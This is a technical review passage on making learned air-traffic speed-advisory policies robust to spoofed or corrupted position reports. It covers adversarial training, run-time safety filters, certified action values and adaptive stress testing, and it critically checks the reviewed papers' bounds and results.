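Training has two phases. Zongo and colleagues first use PPO to train an ordinary policy and its value function on accurate observations, then freeze both. In the second phase, they train a new policy on a mixture of accurate and false observations, using gradients from the frozen "teacher" to generate the false ones. The corruption level varies among 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. The reward always depends on the true positions. An intruder within 500 metres incurs a penalty of up to 0.1 per second, depending on its distance, and one within 100 metres incurs a further penalty of 1.

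Freezing the teacher keeps the attacks from changing while the new policy learns. But the attacks target the teacher's value function, so the formula may stop finding the new policy's worst weaknesses as that policy changes.

Two penalties supplement PPO's usual objective. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

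The invariance penalty compares the new policy's advice for the true state with its advice for the false report. Suppose that, given the true state, the policy assigns a probability of 0.8 to "decelerate" and 0.1 each to "hold" and "accelerate". Given the false report, it assigns 0.4 to "decelerate", 0.5 to "hold" and 0.1 to "accelerate". The divergence is 0.39. It would be zero if the probabilities were the same in both cases.

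A policy that always advised "hold" would incur none of this penalty but would be useless. The anchoring penalty prevents this by growing as the new policy differs more from the teacher on accurate observations. Zongo and colleagues give each penalty a weight of 0.01.

### Results with corrupted reports

Over 100 simulated episodes, the two policies were about equally safe on average when every observation was accurate. The ordinary policy averaged near zero NMACs per episode until R reached about 0.25, after which the average rose quickly to about 18 at R = 0.95. The robust policy's average stayed near zero until R reached about 0.35 and was about 5 at R = 0.95. The robust policy also kept larger minimum distances than the ordinary policy at every corruption level.

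The ordinary policy tolerated corruption up to R = 0.25 without any training on false reports, probably because corruption affects each observation independently. A mistaken "accelerate" that the policy reverses a second later moves a drone forward by only about 2.6 metres. In an 18-second encounter at R = 0.25, the policy receives 13 or 14 accurate reports on average, enough to undo most mistakes.

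An ablation, which tests a method with parts removed, supports using both penalties because the full method did best. With the invariance penalty alone, NMACs were frequent even when every observation was accurate. Zongo and colleagues believe this happened because demanding consistent advice without a stable reference destroys what the network has learned. With anchoring alone, the policy did well at low corruption but got much worse above an R of about 0.5.

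The invariance penalty thus seems to matter most under heavy corruption. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the false reports themselves. A version trained on false reports with neither penalty would have helped to answer this, as would one trained on random errors of the same size. The main comparison leaves the same question open, since its only baseline is a policy trained without errors. A stronger test would include policies trained with random noise or against a learned adversary, and an ordinary policy trained to keep aircraft farther apart.

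The robust policy may also have achieved some of its safety by making flights take longer. The reward penalizes closeness and speed changes but not slow progress, and the two reported measures, NMACs and minimum distance, don't include flight time.

### What the bound guarantees

Zongo and colleagues also derive a limit on how much expected reward corruption can cost. It uses B, the average KL divergence between the advice for true and false observations, and Qmax, the largest size that the total discounted reward after any action can reach. For a single decision, the expected loss is at most Qmax√(2B). Corruption can recur at every later decision, so they multiply by R and add up the discounted losses:

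expected loss ≤ γR/(1 − γ) × Qmax√(2B)

The paper gives no figure for the B that training achieved. The 0.01 it reports is the weight on the penalty, which is a different quantity. If B happened to be 0.01 as well, the limit for one decision would be 0.14 Qmax, which says something useful. With D2MAV-A's discount factor of 0.99 and R = 0.35, the limit for the whole flight is

0.99 × 0.35/0.01 × Qmax × √0.02 ≈ 4.9 Qmax

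This guarantees nothing, because total reward always lies between −Qmax and +Qmax, so no loss can exceed 2 Qmax anyway. Here the loss can't exceed Qmax, because none of the rewards are positive. B would have to be about 0.000004 to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of Qmax. False reports could then shift the advisory probabilities by only about 0.14 percentage points on average.

The step from one decision to the whole flight also contains a mistake. The paper defines the value under corruption using V(Ξ), the expected reward if the traffic were as the false report describes it. A policy that always holds speed gives the same advice for every report, so B is zero and the formula gives a maximum loss of zero. Yet V(Ξ) is lower than V(S) whenever the false report describes more dangerous traffic, so the loss as the paper defines it is above zero. The argument works if the loss is instead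 defined as the reward lost by acting on false reports in the real traffic, and B is an average over the situations those actions lead to.

Even a small and correctly defined loss would not measure the probability of a collision. Under this reward, a loss of 0.1 could mean a hundred extra speed changes or a one-in-ten chance of spending a second within 100 metres of another drone. B is also an average, so it could stay small even if the advice changed completely in a few dangerous encounters. A safety case for this policy would therefore have to be based on measured NMAC rates.

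### False alarms and hidden danger

The same confusion between acting on a report and being in the traffic it describes affects the choice of attack. The adversary picks the report with the lowest value, and value is usually low when intruders are close and getting closer, so the false report will often make the traffic look more dangerous than it is. Two drones 200 metres apart may appear to be 80 metres apart, and a policy acting on this report will slow a drone down unnecessarily.

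Unnecessary braking can still cause NMACs. A drone may slow into the path of the one behind it, or two drones that had settled which goes first may both give way. Errors this large can also make an intruder appear on the wrong side of the ownship. For example, if a drone is 110 metres behind the ownship, and the reported positions place the ownship 60 metres too far back and the follower 60 metres too far forward, the follower appears to be 10 metres ahead. Slowing down would be the right response to an aircraft ahead, but here it closes the real gap. Mistakes like these may account for many of the 18 NMACs per episode under the ordinary policy.

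Training against this adversary gives the policy little practice with reports that hide danger. The same two drones, 200 metres apart and closing, could appear to be 320 metres apart, and an attacker who wants a collision would prefer that error. A policy trained mostly on exaggerated danger could learn to discount alarming reports, because many were false in training. But if it learned to keep wider gaps, those would also help when danger is hidden. The published results aren't enough to tell which of these happens.

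Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, use an adversary that does hide danger. It increases the apparent distance between drones and makes drones that are closing look as if they are moving apart. The corruption level also has another meaning there:

observation = (1 − R) × true state + R × false state

R is now an intensity, so at 0.35 every report can be wrong by up to 21 metres per coordinate. In the other study, 35 per cent of reports can be wrong by up to 60 metres and the rest are exact, so the two papers' results at the same R are not comparable. Zongo and Wei use this adversary to test run-time corrections on a policy trained with accurate observations, so neither paper shows how the robust policy performs when danger is hidden.

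A more direct adversary would look for the report that leads to the worst advice in the real traffic. With Q(S, a) for the expected reward after advisory a in the true state, and P(a | Ξ) for the probability that the policy gives this advisory when it sees Ξ, the adversary would minimize

Σₐ P(a | Ξ) Q(S, a)

This would select a false alarm when braking is the harmful choice and a hidden intruder when holding speed is the harmful choice. It needs an estimate of Q for each of the three advisories. PPO doesn't learn Q, but a simulator could estimate it by simulating what happens after each advisory. This would be slower than computing the gradient of V, but it would only have to run during training.

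### Errors that last

Both the training and the tests treat corruption as independent from one second to the next. Real errors often persist for longer, and a careful spoofer starts with signals that match the real ones and then shifts them slowly. If the false position drifts by 1 metre per second, it is 60 metres off after a minute, although no single step looks suspicious.

The effect of a corruption level of 0.35 depends on whether reports are corrupted independently. If they are, the chance that all 18 reports in an encounter are false is about 6 in a billion. If an attack instead lasts for the whole encounter and affects 35 per cent of encounters, those encounters contain no accurate report. The results at R = 0.95 are a better guide to a lasting attack, because about 40 per cent of 18-second encounters then have no accurate report. At that level, the robust policy still had about 5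 NMACs per episode.

Independent corruption is also unrealistically easy to detect. It can move a drone's reported position by 60 metres or more in one second, although the drone's top speed is 36 metres per second. A simple check of each position against the last could reject many such jumps, but it would miss slow drift. Training on drifting errors, with a policy that remembers earlier reports, would represent the threat more closely.

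In another respect, the simulated attack is stronger than a real one. The formula calculates a separate false observation of the traffic for each ownship, so two drones can receive different false positions for the same intruder at the same time. In reality, a spoofed drone broadcasts one position to everyone, and an error shared by every drone in the area cancels out in the distances between them. Tests with shared false broadcasts would show how much these differences matter.

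The model omits message delay and lost messages. At 20 metres per second, a position that is three seconds old is off by 60 metres, the largest error used in the policy's training. After five seconds, the error equals the NMAC distance. In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues include lost communications, sensor defects and navigation noise. Their centralised system, which resolves conflicts for many aircraft, reduced the risk of NMACs compared with a baseline learned policy. It had more trouble in mixed traffic with intruders that changed their intentions during the flight.

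## Run-time checks: correcting the input or overriding the advice

Adversarial training prepares a policy for the errors that its designers thought to simulate. A run-time check operates during flight, after the policy has been trained. In the general approach, called run-time assurance, a simple component that people can verify monitors a complex one that they can't, and takes over when the complex one is about to break a safety limit.

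*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case in which the complex component was a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

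Just as the system didn't require information about why the pilot had stopped flying, a check on speed advice wouldn't depend on how the network works. The check would therefore be no harder to verify for a larger network, and developers could retrain the network without verifying the check again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the main controller is safe, because they regard the check as an addition to that evidence.

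### Switching to a trusted backup

The simplest design has a monitor and a backup rule:

advice = the backup's, if the traffic is about to leave the safe set

advice = the policy's, otherwise

The safe set contains only situations from which the backup can keep the aircraft legally separated from then on. In the earlier example, two drones are due at a right-angle crossing at the same moment, and the backup slows one of them as hard as the simulator allows. To keep them 100 metres apart, the backup must start about 11 seconds before the crossing, when they are about 300 metres apart. At 200 metres apart, they are still legally separated, but starting the same manoeuvre then would leave them passing only about 60 metres apart.

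For airliners, a speed-only backup would have to start much earlier, almost 13 minutes ahead in the crossing example with a 20-knot slowdown. A monitor would need to predict the traffic that far ahead, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions can become more sensitive to noise. A practical backup for airliners therefore needs turns or altitude changes. Fixed-wing aircraft can also circle in a clear area until someone resolves the traffic conflict.

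The monitor also needs a rule for when to hand control back to the policy. If it does so as soon as the traffic returns to the safe set, the policy may repeat the advice that caused the problem, and the aircraft could alternate between slowing down and speeding up. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the traffic meets a separate release condition.

### Collision avoidance as the last layer

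The onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, is an independent check that acts after speed advice has failed. It measures the distance to another aircraft by interrogating its transponder, so a satellite-navigation fault that misleads the policy does not corrupt that distance. In *Plan-and-Avoid*, Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi (2026) consider such a reactive layer necessary even when a planner resolves conflicts minutes ahead, because aircraft can depart from their plans after the planner has issued its advice.

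Speed advice and a vertical instruction can compete for the same engine power, though they usually don't contradict each other directly. At 450 knots, gaining 20 knots takes about as much energy as climbing 800 feet. An airliner following "accelerate" advice when the collision-avoidance system orders a climb may therefore climb too slowly. "Decelerate" conflicts with an order to descend because a descending aircraft tends to gain speed.

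Policies that also advise on altitude can contradict the collision-avoidance system. Such a contradiction contributed to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. Collision-avoidance instructions therefore have to take priority, and the speed-advice system should stop advising any aircraft that receives one until the encounter is over.

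The neighbouring aircraft remain a problem. D2MAV-A's input doesn't include altitude, so the policy may keep slowing other aircraft for one that has already climbed out of their way. It also can't account for traffic at the altitude the climbing aircraft is about to enter. Developers need to simulate both systems running together to find out how often either of these happens.

### Estimating the worst traffic state

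Zongo and Wei tested two filters on small drones. Both start by estimating how dangerous the real traffic could be, given what the policy observes. Observation errors grow with R, up to 60 metres per position coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed at R = 1, while headings stay correct. Since R is unknown in flight, the filters use an assumed bound, Rmax.

With Rmax = 0.7, any coordinate may be wrong by 42 metres. The filter moves each drone 42 metres towards the other along each axis, so drones seen 200 metres apart along one axis count as 116 metres apart. It also adjusts each speed by 1.4 metres per second in whichever direction makes the drones approach each other faster.

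The printed formula is wrong because it subtracts 84 metres from each component of the offset between the drones without stopping at zero. An offset of 200 metres east and 10 metres north becomes 116 metres east and 74 metres south, a distance of 138 metres. The closest positions consistent with the observation are 116 metres apart, with no north–south offset. The formula therefore underestimates the danger and puts the intruder on the wrong side of the ownship's track.

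This overshoot happens whenever either component is under 84 metres, which is common for drones following one another along a route. When the two components add up to less than 84 metres, the "worst" state puts the drones farther apart than the observed one does. Stopping each shift when the component reaches zero would fix both problems. The paper doesn't mention such a limit, although the simulation code may include one.

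The formula also handles only one pair of aircraft at a time. A drone with one intruder ahead and another behind can't move towards both, and the policy's input contains only one position for the drone. Zongo and Wei don't explain how they combine the pairs.

### The barrier and its condition

Action filtering uses a control barrier function, a number h that measures how safe the traffic is. For drones at distance d, with a minimum distance D of 100 metres,

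h = d² − D² + α(r · v)

where r is the ownship's position relative to the intruder and v is its relative velocity. The product r · v is negative when the drones are getting closer. The factor α, in seconds, determines how much the closing speed counts, and the main results use 5 seconds. For h to be zero or more,

closing speed ≤ (d² − D²) / (αd)

This allows 30 metres per second at a distance of 200 metres, 6 at 116 metres and none at 100 metres.

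The control barrier condition limits how quickly h may fall from one second to the next:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

With γ = 0.2, h can lose at most a fifth of its value each second, so if it starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative as long as every step satisfies the condition.

The action filter predicts h one second ahead for each of the three advisories. Of those that satisfy the condition, it chooses the one closest to the policy's own. If none satisfies the condition, it chooses the advisory with the highest predicted h.

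Suppose the ownship is 200 metres behind another drone on the same route and closing at 5 metres per second. In the observed state, h is 25,000, and both "hold" and "decelerate" pass. In the worst state at Rmax = 0.7, the gap is 116 metres, the closing speed is 7.8 metres per second, and h is about −1,070. The next value of h must be at least −850. Only "decelerate" achieves this, with a predicted value of about −630, so the filter overrides "hold" or "accelerate".

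Observation filtering replaces the observed positions and speeds with worst-case values, and the aircraft follows whatever the policy advises for that input. It doesn't use the barrier condition. In the same example, the policy receives a gap of 116 metres.

### What the filters achieved

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes per setting, with about 65 drones in each. Action filtering gave no measurable improvement in the main comparison with any of the bounds they assumed. It seldom changed the policy's advice with bounds up to 0.7. With a bound of 1.0 and nearly accurate signals, it changed almost every advisory, but near mid-air collisions (NMACs) didn't fall.

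Observation filtering worked much better. The table gives NMACs per episode at Rmax = 0.7. The last column shows the position error per coordinate left after the filter's 42-metre shift, if the simulated adversary always uses its full limit.

| Actual R | Unfiltered | Observation filter | Remaining error per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 42 m too close |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 27 m too close |
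| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 21 m too close |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 12 m too close |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 3 m too far |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 18 m too far |
| Mean over all tested levels | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

The average minimum distance between drones also rose, from 250 to 375 metres. With clean signals, NMACs rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, or from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes, so chance could explain some of the difference. But the filter also caused extra NMACs with clean signals at Rmax = 1.0, and false alarms are a plausible cause in both cases.

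The last column suggests caution about the 90 per cent reduction. The adversary makes drones look farther apart, and the filter moves their reported positions back together along the same axes. When R and Rmax are equal, the filter can restore the true positions exactly. But it could make a different error worse. If a fault makes two drones 200 metres apart look 116 metres apart, the filter makes them look 32 metres apart. Zongo and Wei didn't test the filter against the adversary in the earlier training study, which often exaggerates danger in this way.

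That earlier adversary also seems to have been much more damaging to an ordinary policy. It caused about 18 NMACs per episode at R = 0.95, while the unfiltered policy in this study had only 0.67 at R close to 1. The two papers define R differently, but the definitions nearly coincide in that range. The comparison is still rough because the earlier study also included heading errors.

The observation filter's effect depends heavily on the assumed bound, Rmax. With Rmax = 0.1, the filter shifts each drone by only 6 metres, and NMACs remained high once R reached 0.25. Zongo and Wei suggest an Rmax of 0.7 to 1.0 for streets between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs. They acknowledge that larger values can lengthen flights but didn't measure by how much.

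### Why overriding the policy helped so little

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier condition covers one second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. An override can interrupt such a sequence. Observation filtering leaves the sequence to the policy and changes only the traffic observations it responds to.

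A lack of coordination may also contribute. When two drones approach a crossing symmetrically, each drone's filter treats the other's speed as constant. Both filters may then select "decelerate", overriding any learned convention about which drone gives way. Observation filtering leaves such a convention in place.

The barrier itself becomes misleading when α is large. For two drones on a collision course with closing speed c,

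h = d² − D² − αdc

Below a distance of αc/2, this value rises as the drones get closer. At a right-angle crossing, two drones flying at 20 metres per second close at 28 metres per second, so this distance is 71 metres for α = 5 seconds and 283 metres for α = 20 seconds. With α = 20 seconds and Rmax = 0.7, if these drones appear 200 metres apart, all three advisories, including "accelerate", satisfy the condition, so the filter would leave even the worst advice unchanged.

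This fits the finding that action filtering got worse as α increased. Zongo and Wei write in their discussion that filtering was worse than no filter at 20 seconds, although in a figure caption they describe it as near the unfiltered level. They report only "moderate" NMAC rates at 1 second, so a different barrier might have helped somewhat.

They also report that observation filtering is insensitive to α, and present this as a sign of robustness. But their formulas for the worst-case positions and speeds don't contain α, so changing it can't affect the filter.

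Zongo and Wei don't dismiss barrier methods in general. They designed this barrier by hand and added it to a policy trained without one, and the filter had only three coarse actions to choose from. Training the policy and a learned barrier together could give better results.

### What the action filter can guarantee

Zongo and Wei concede that only action filtering offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. A regulator could check the barrier condition without examining the network, whereas the safety of observation filtering depends on how the policy responds to the altered input. They suggest this could justify action filtering where certification requires proof, despite its poor results.

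The guarantee holds only if the true errors lie within the assumed bound, h starts at zero or above, and at least one advisory satisfies the condition at every later step. The last requirement can fail even when the situation counts as safe under the barrier. In the backup example, the two drones are 200 metres apart and closing at 28 metres per second, just under the barrier's limit of 30. If one brakes hard while the other holds its speed, they still pass only about 60 metres apart, and accelerating is worse. At some point before the crossing, no advisory can satisfy the condition. Such cases were a negligible share of decisions in the simulations, but that share covers all decisions, so it is weak evidence about the dangerous ones.

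The prediction also assumes that the other drone keeps its speed and heading for the next second. In the earlier example of one drone following another, "decelerate" gave a predicted h of about −630, within the limit of −850. If the drone ahead also follows an ordinary advisory to slow by one step during that second, h falls to about −2,510 and the condition fails.

A stronger filter would require the condition to hold for all three advisories that the other drone might follow. It would override the policy more often and still wouldn't cover an unexpected turn. The printed prediction also ignores speed limits, so for a drone already at its minimum of 7.5 metres per second, a "decelerate" advisory produces a predicted slowdown that the drone can't carry out.

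Hobbs and colleagues point out that a proof about a model no longer applies when the real system differs significantly from the model. One remedy is to include the possible differences in the model and prove safety for all of them. For air traffic, this means limiting how sharply other aircraft may turn, climb or change speed, and ensuring they stay within those limits. Allowing for larger differences reduces the set of situations that the filter can certify.

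### Certified action values

Another method considers the worst case separately for each advisory, using a network that estimates Q, the expected reward after each advisory. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) calculates a lower limit on each advisory's Q that is guaranteed to hold for every state the observation errors allow. The method then picks the advisory with the highest lower limit.

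To find this limit, the method passes a range of values through the network instead of a single input. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. If a unit's input must lie between 1 and 3, the unit changes nothing. If the input could be anywhere from −1 to 3, the method encloses the possible outputs between two straight lines. The whole network then has a lower limit that is linear in its inputs, and its minimum is

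Q_low(a) = c + Σᵢ Aᵢoᵢ − Σᵢ εᵢ|Aᵢ|

where oᵢ is an observed number, εᵢ is its largest possible error, and the calculation supplies A and c. The last term resembles the formula for attacks in adversarial training, but that formula is an approximation that can miss the worst case. This one can't miss it, though it may be too pessimistic.

Suppose the possible values are −0.50 to 0 for "hold", −0.12 to −0.05 for "decelerate" and −0.80 to −0.10 for "accelerate". The rule chooses "decelerate". Its value is at least −0.12 and no advisory can exceed 0, so it can be at most 0.12 worse than the best advice for the true state. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference a certificate. Considering each advisory separately also helps when one intruder is ahead and another behind, because the worst error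 for "accelerate" brings the intruder ahead closer, while the worst error for "decelerate" brings the one behind closer.

The certificate assumes that the network's values are correct, so it doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart. A badly trained network can produce a tight certificate for bad advice. The values also assume good decisions later in the flight, when the observations may still be wrong.

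In simulations, a vehicle avoiding another moving agent collided less often when the rule allowed for position errors. But when the assumed error was too large, the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The range of possible positions then included situations far from the training data, where the learned values were unreliable. Everett and colleagues also tested an agent that tried to collide with the vehicle. Assuming a larger position error reduced collisions because the vehicle kept a wider gap, although the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attempts to collide.

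For normally distributed errors, Everett and colleagues suggest setting each limit at two standard deviations, which gives about 95 per cent confidence for each input. But if 24 inputs have independent errors, all of them stay within these limits only about a third of the time. Joint confidence of 95 per cent requires limits of about 3.1 standard deviations, which makes the advice more cautious.

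Applying the method to D2MAV-A would take more work, because PPO doesn't learn Q. Everett and colleagues propose using the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, but they tested a Q-network. These scores don't measure how bad an outcome would be. Adding the same amount to all three scores in one state leaves the policy's advice there unchanged, but can change which advisory has the best worst-case score. Training a separate Q-network would be a sounder basis. The calculation would be fast enough, since it took about 2 milliseconds for a small network.

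### Planning without a learned policy

Plan-and-Avoid protects one priority flight, such as a light aircraft gliding to an emergency landing, by changing the plans of the aircraft around it. It chooses these changes without a learned policy. For each conflict, it tries a change of speed, a change of altitude, a longer route and then a diversion, and uses the first that resolves the conflict. Aircraft still on the ground wait there.

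An optimiser searches for the smallest change that keeps the aircraft clear of the priority flight without increasing the risk to other traffic. It allows for position errors by increasing the required distance. If the two aircraft's errors exceed their limits with probabilities of at most p₁ and p₂ respectively, adding both limits to the required distance keeps the chance of an undetected breach at or below p₁ + p₂. This holds for any error distribution, even if the two errors are related. If each error exceeds its limit 5 per cent of the time, the chance of an undetected breach is guaranteed only to be at most 10 per cent, so a safety case needs much wider limits.

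Tekaslan and colleagues simulated more than 900 emergency landings among recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. The method found a solution for all 575 conflicts and took at most 5.7 seconds, including one second for communication. Speed changes were the most common solution, at 36.2 per cent. They resolved 208 of the 418 conflicts with aircraft already in the air. For the other 210, the optimiser found no speed-only solution within its one-second limit. The speed changes began on average 380 seconds, and at least 138 seconds, before the predicted conflict.

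The method requires every aircraft to share its planned route, receive instructions by datalink and follow them. A conflict counted as "resolved" if the planned paths satisfied the conditions. Only some cases also went through a detailed flight simulation. The results cover conflicts with a single priority flight, so they don't show how well the method would manage a whole sector in which every aircraft has equal priority.

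Even so, a planner like this could serve as the trusted backup for a learned policy. A separate program can check each proposed path against the required distance, so nobody has to verify the optimiser itself. The monitor would switch to the planner only while a checked plan was still available. The planner would also need a current route for every nearby aircraft, so if an intruder stopped sharing its route, the collision-avoidance system would have to handle that encounter.

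## Stress testing and formal verification

To decide when a backup should take over, developers need to know which traffic situations make the policy fail. Random simulation finds few of them once a system works reasonably well. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites nearly six million simulated encounters in which the onboard collision-avoidance system ACAS X failed to prevent 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. At that rate, a sample of 100 encounters would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including one.

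Many failures also occur only after a particular sequence of events. If a single aircraft can slow down, hold speed or speed up at each of the 45 decisions in a nine-minute manoeuvre, there are about 3 × 10²¹ possible sequences. Perhaps only a few of them bring it too close to another aircraft.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary in simulation to make the tested system fail. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 and used it on prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing the system. Their adversary controls events that a normal simulation leaves to chance, mainly how pilots fly when they are not following an instruction. Its reward has three parts:

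- a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in an NMAC
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft
- log p(x | s) at each earlier step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of the pilots' behaviour x in situation s

The distance term distinguishes near misses from harmless passes, so the search can pursue the near misses. The log terms add up to the logarithm of the sequence's likelihood, so among failures, more likely ones earn a higher reward. Suppose pilots hold their speed at 98 per cent of decisions, and slow down or speed up at 1 per cent each. A failure that needs ten speed changes is about 10¹⁸ times less likely than one of the same length that needs a single change, and its reward is lower by 41. Without the log terms, the search could return scenarios in which pilots fly straight at each other, which no system can always prevent.

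The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the search couldn't read its internal state. Instead, it chose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, which lets the search go back to a promising moment and try a different continuation. At each such moment, it either tries a new seed or picks the known seed with the highest value of

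Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to this moment and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed. The second term favours seeds that it has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.

The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18 per cent is the share of starting situations from which a search aimed at finding failures could reach one, not a failure rate.

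Someone still has to judge each failure. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb began its climb from below the other. Other failures occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it, behaviour that Lee and colleagues consider very rare.

One of the three-aircraft failures revealed a design weakness in ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, each of three aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two. All three then get the same instruction and gain no vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

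### An adversary in the traffic

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applied stress testing to speed advice. It tested Brittain and Wei's 2019 policy, a forerunner of D2MAV-A, in a sector with two crossing routes. In each episode, 30 Airbus A320s entered 4 to 6 minutes apart. The measure is the average number of failed aircraft per episode, meaning those that lose separation. A single loss of separation normally adds two to the count.

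The first search uses PPO to train an adversary that controls one, two or five of the aircraft. The adversary has the same three speed choices as the policy, but it earns a reward where the policy receives a penalty. This reward is up to 1 for coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft.

In the second search, every aircraft follows the policy while Bayesian optimisation varies the speed limits in the simulator. A statistical model uses the settings tested so far to predict the number of failures at any other setting x, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The search then tests the setting with the highest

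μ(x) + kσ(x)

With a larger k, the search more often tests settings where the prediction is uncertain. The minimum speed can range from 156 to 280 knots and the maximum from 300 to 346 knots.

The third search is a hybrid that sets the minimum speed and the number of adversarial aircraft, then steers those aircraft. Guo and colleagues compared each search with random choices.

| What the search controls | Failed aircraft, search | Failed aircraft, random | Type of figure |
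|---|---|---|---|
| 1 aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 | average over 200 episodes |
| 2 aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 | average over 200 episodes |
| 5 aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 | average over 200 episodes |
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 | worst setting found |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 | worst setting found |
| Minimum speed and 1, 2 or 5 aircraft | 7.00 | 4.80 | worst setting found |

With one adversary, an average of 2.02 aircraft failed per episode, 1.84 of them through losses of separation between the adversary and an aircraft following the policy. The simulation removes the adversary after its first loss of separation, so it can normally add only two failed aircraft per episode. The adversary therefore caused a loss of separation in about 92 per cent of episodes, compared with about 52 per cent for an aircraft that changed speed at random.

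The lower half of the table needs more caution because each figure is the highest that any setting reached. All six are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that Guo and colleagues ran only five or ten episodes per setting. If a search tried 50 settings for ten episodes each, and every setting had a true average of 1.0 failed aircraft, the highest result would typically be about 2 by chance alone. The difference between 1.60 and 1.00 may therefore mean little. A result of 5.40 is much less likely to be due to chance, but rerunning that setting for several hundred new episodes would give a fairer estimate.

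The paper doesn't give the speed limits that produced the 5.40, but a narrow range is a likely cause. Limits of 280 and 300 knots, for example, would let the policy vary speed by only 20 knots. If so, the failure is plausible, because an airliner's usable speed range shrinks as it flies higher or carries more weight. Developers could respond by declaring a minimum width for the speed range in the policy's operational domain.

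### Aircraft that do not respond

Guo and colleagues also added aircraft that had lost communication, which received no information about the others and held their speed throughout. The tests combined one, two or five adversaries with one, two, five or ten aircraft out of contact. Failures peaked at 13.12 aircraft per episode, with five adversaries and ten aircraft out of contact. When the five adversaries acted randomly, the figure was 9.27.

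The more worrying result is that aircraft following the policy lost separation from an aircraft that was out of contact, a problem that doesn't depend on an adversary. With one adversary and one aircraft out of contact, these losses added 0.97 failed aircraft per episode, so an aircraft that only held its speed lost separation in about half the episodes. The losses added 1.04 failed aircraft per episode when the adversary acted at random, so the adversary's skill made no real difference.

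Holding speed was almost as dangerous as changing it at random. The policy was trained only with aircraft that follow it, so its advice probably depends on other aircraft giving way in some encounters. Holding speed is also the most plausible failure in the study, since it could result from a pilot declining the advice, a broken data link or an aircraft lacking the equipment.

The paper describes aircraft that can't receive information, but doesn't say that they stop sending it. An aircraft that also stops transmitting could be more dangerous, because the others can try to avoid an out-of-contact aircraft only if they know where it is. To test this, the simulator would have to remove the aircraft from every other aircraft's observations.

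### Using the failures to improve the policy

The adversary's reward in the 2023 study has no likelihood term, unlike the reward that Lee and colleagues used. The reward is the same for a slow drift in speed as for a series of abrupt changes that no pilot would make, if both bring the aircraft equally close for equally long. The results show that failures exist, but not how often they would occur. Adding log-likelihoods from recorded speed changes would steer the search towards plausible failures. Even then, the likelihood of one failure wouldn't give the total failure rate, which requires statistical estimation over all the ways to fail.

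Guo and colleagues suggest using the failures to revise the policy, but they didn't test this. Developers would first check whether speed advice could have prevented each failure. They can replay the encounter with the adversary's speeds fixed while the threatened aircraft tries other advisories. If one works, the encounter is useful for training. If none works after a thorough search, more training on it is unlikely to help, and the aircraft needs a turn, a change of altitude or an earlier handover to the controller.

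Developers should train the policy on useful failures alongside ordinary traffic, because a policy trained mainly against adversaries could learn to slow down for every neighbour. They should also hold some failures back for testing. After retraining the policy, they would have to train a new adversary, since the old one learned the old policy's weaknesses.

Retraining can also introduce new failures. Lee and colleagues developed differential stress testing to look for these. It runs two systems on the same random seeds and rewards the search when only one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. Among 2,700 starting encounters, they found 10 from which only ACAS X had an NMAC and, in a second search, 22 from which only TCAS did. The same method could compare a retrained speed policy with its predecessor.

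### When a search finds nothing

When a search for ACAS X failures found no near mid-air collision (NMAC), Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from that starting point or the search had missed one. The number of NMACs found kept growing with computing time, so some of the searches that found none had probably stopped too early.

Tests with a learned adversary are also uncertain because the adversary may train poorly. With two adversaries and one out-of-contact aircraft, the trained adversaries caused slightly fewer failures than random actions, 3.14 against 3.26. With two out-of-contact aircraft, they caused far more, 6.03 against 3.81. Adding one aircraft that holds its speed can't easily explain this change. More likely, the adversaries in the first test had learned a poor strategy.

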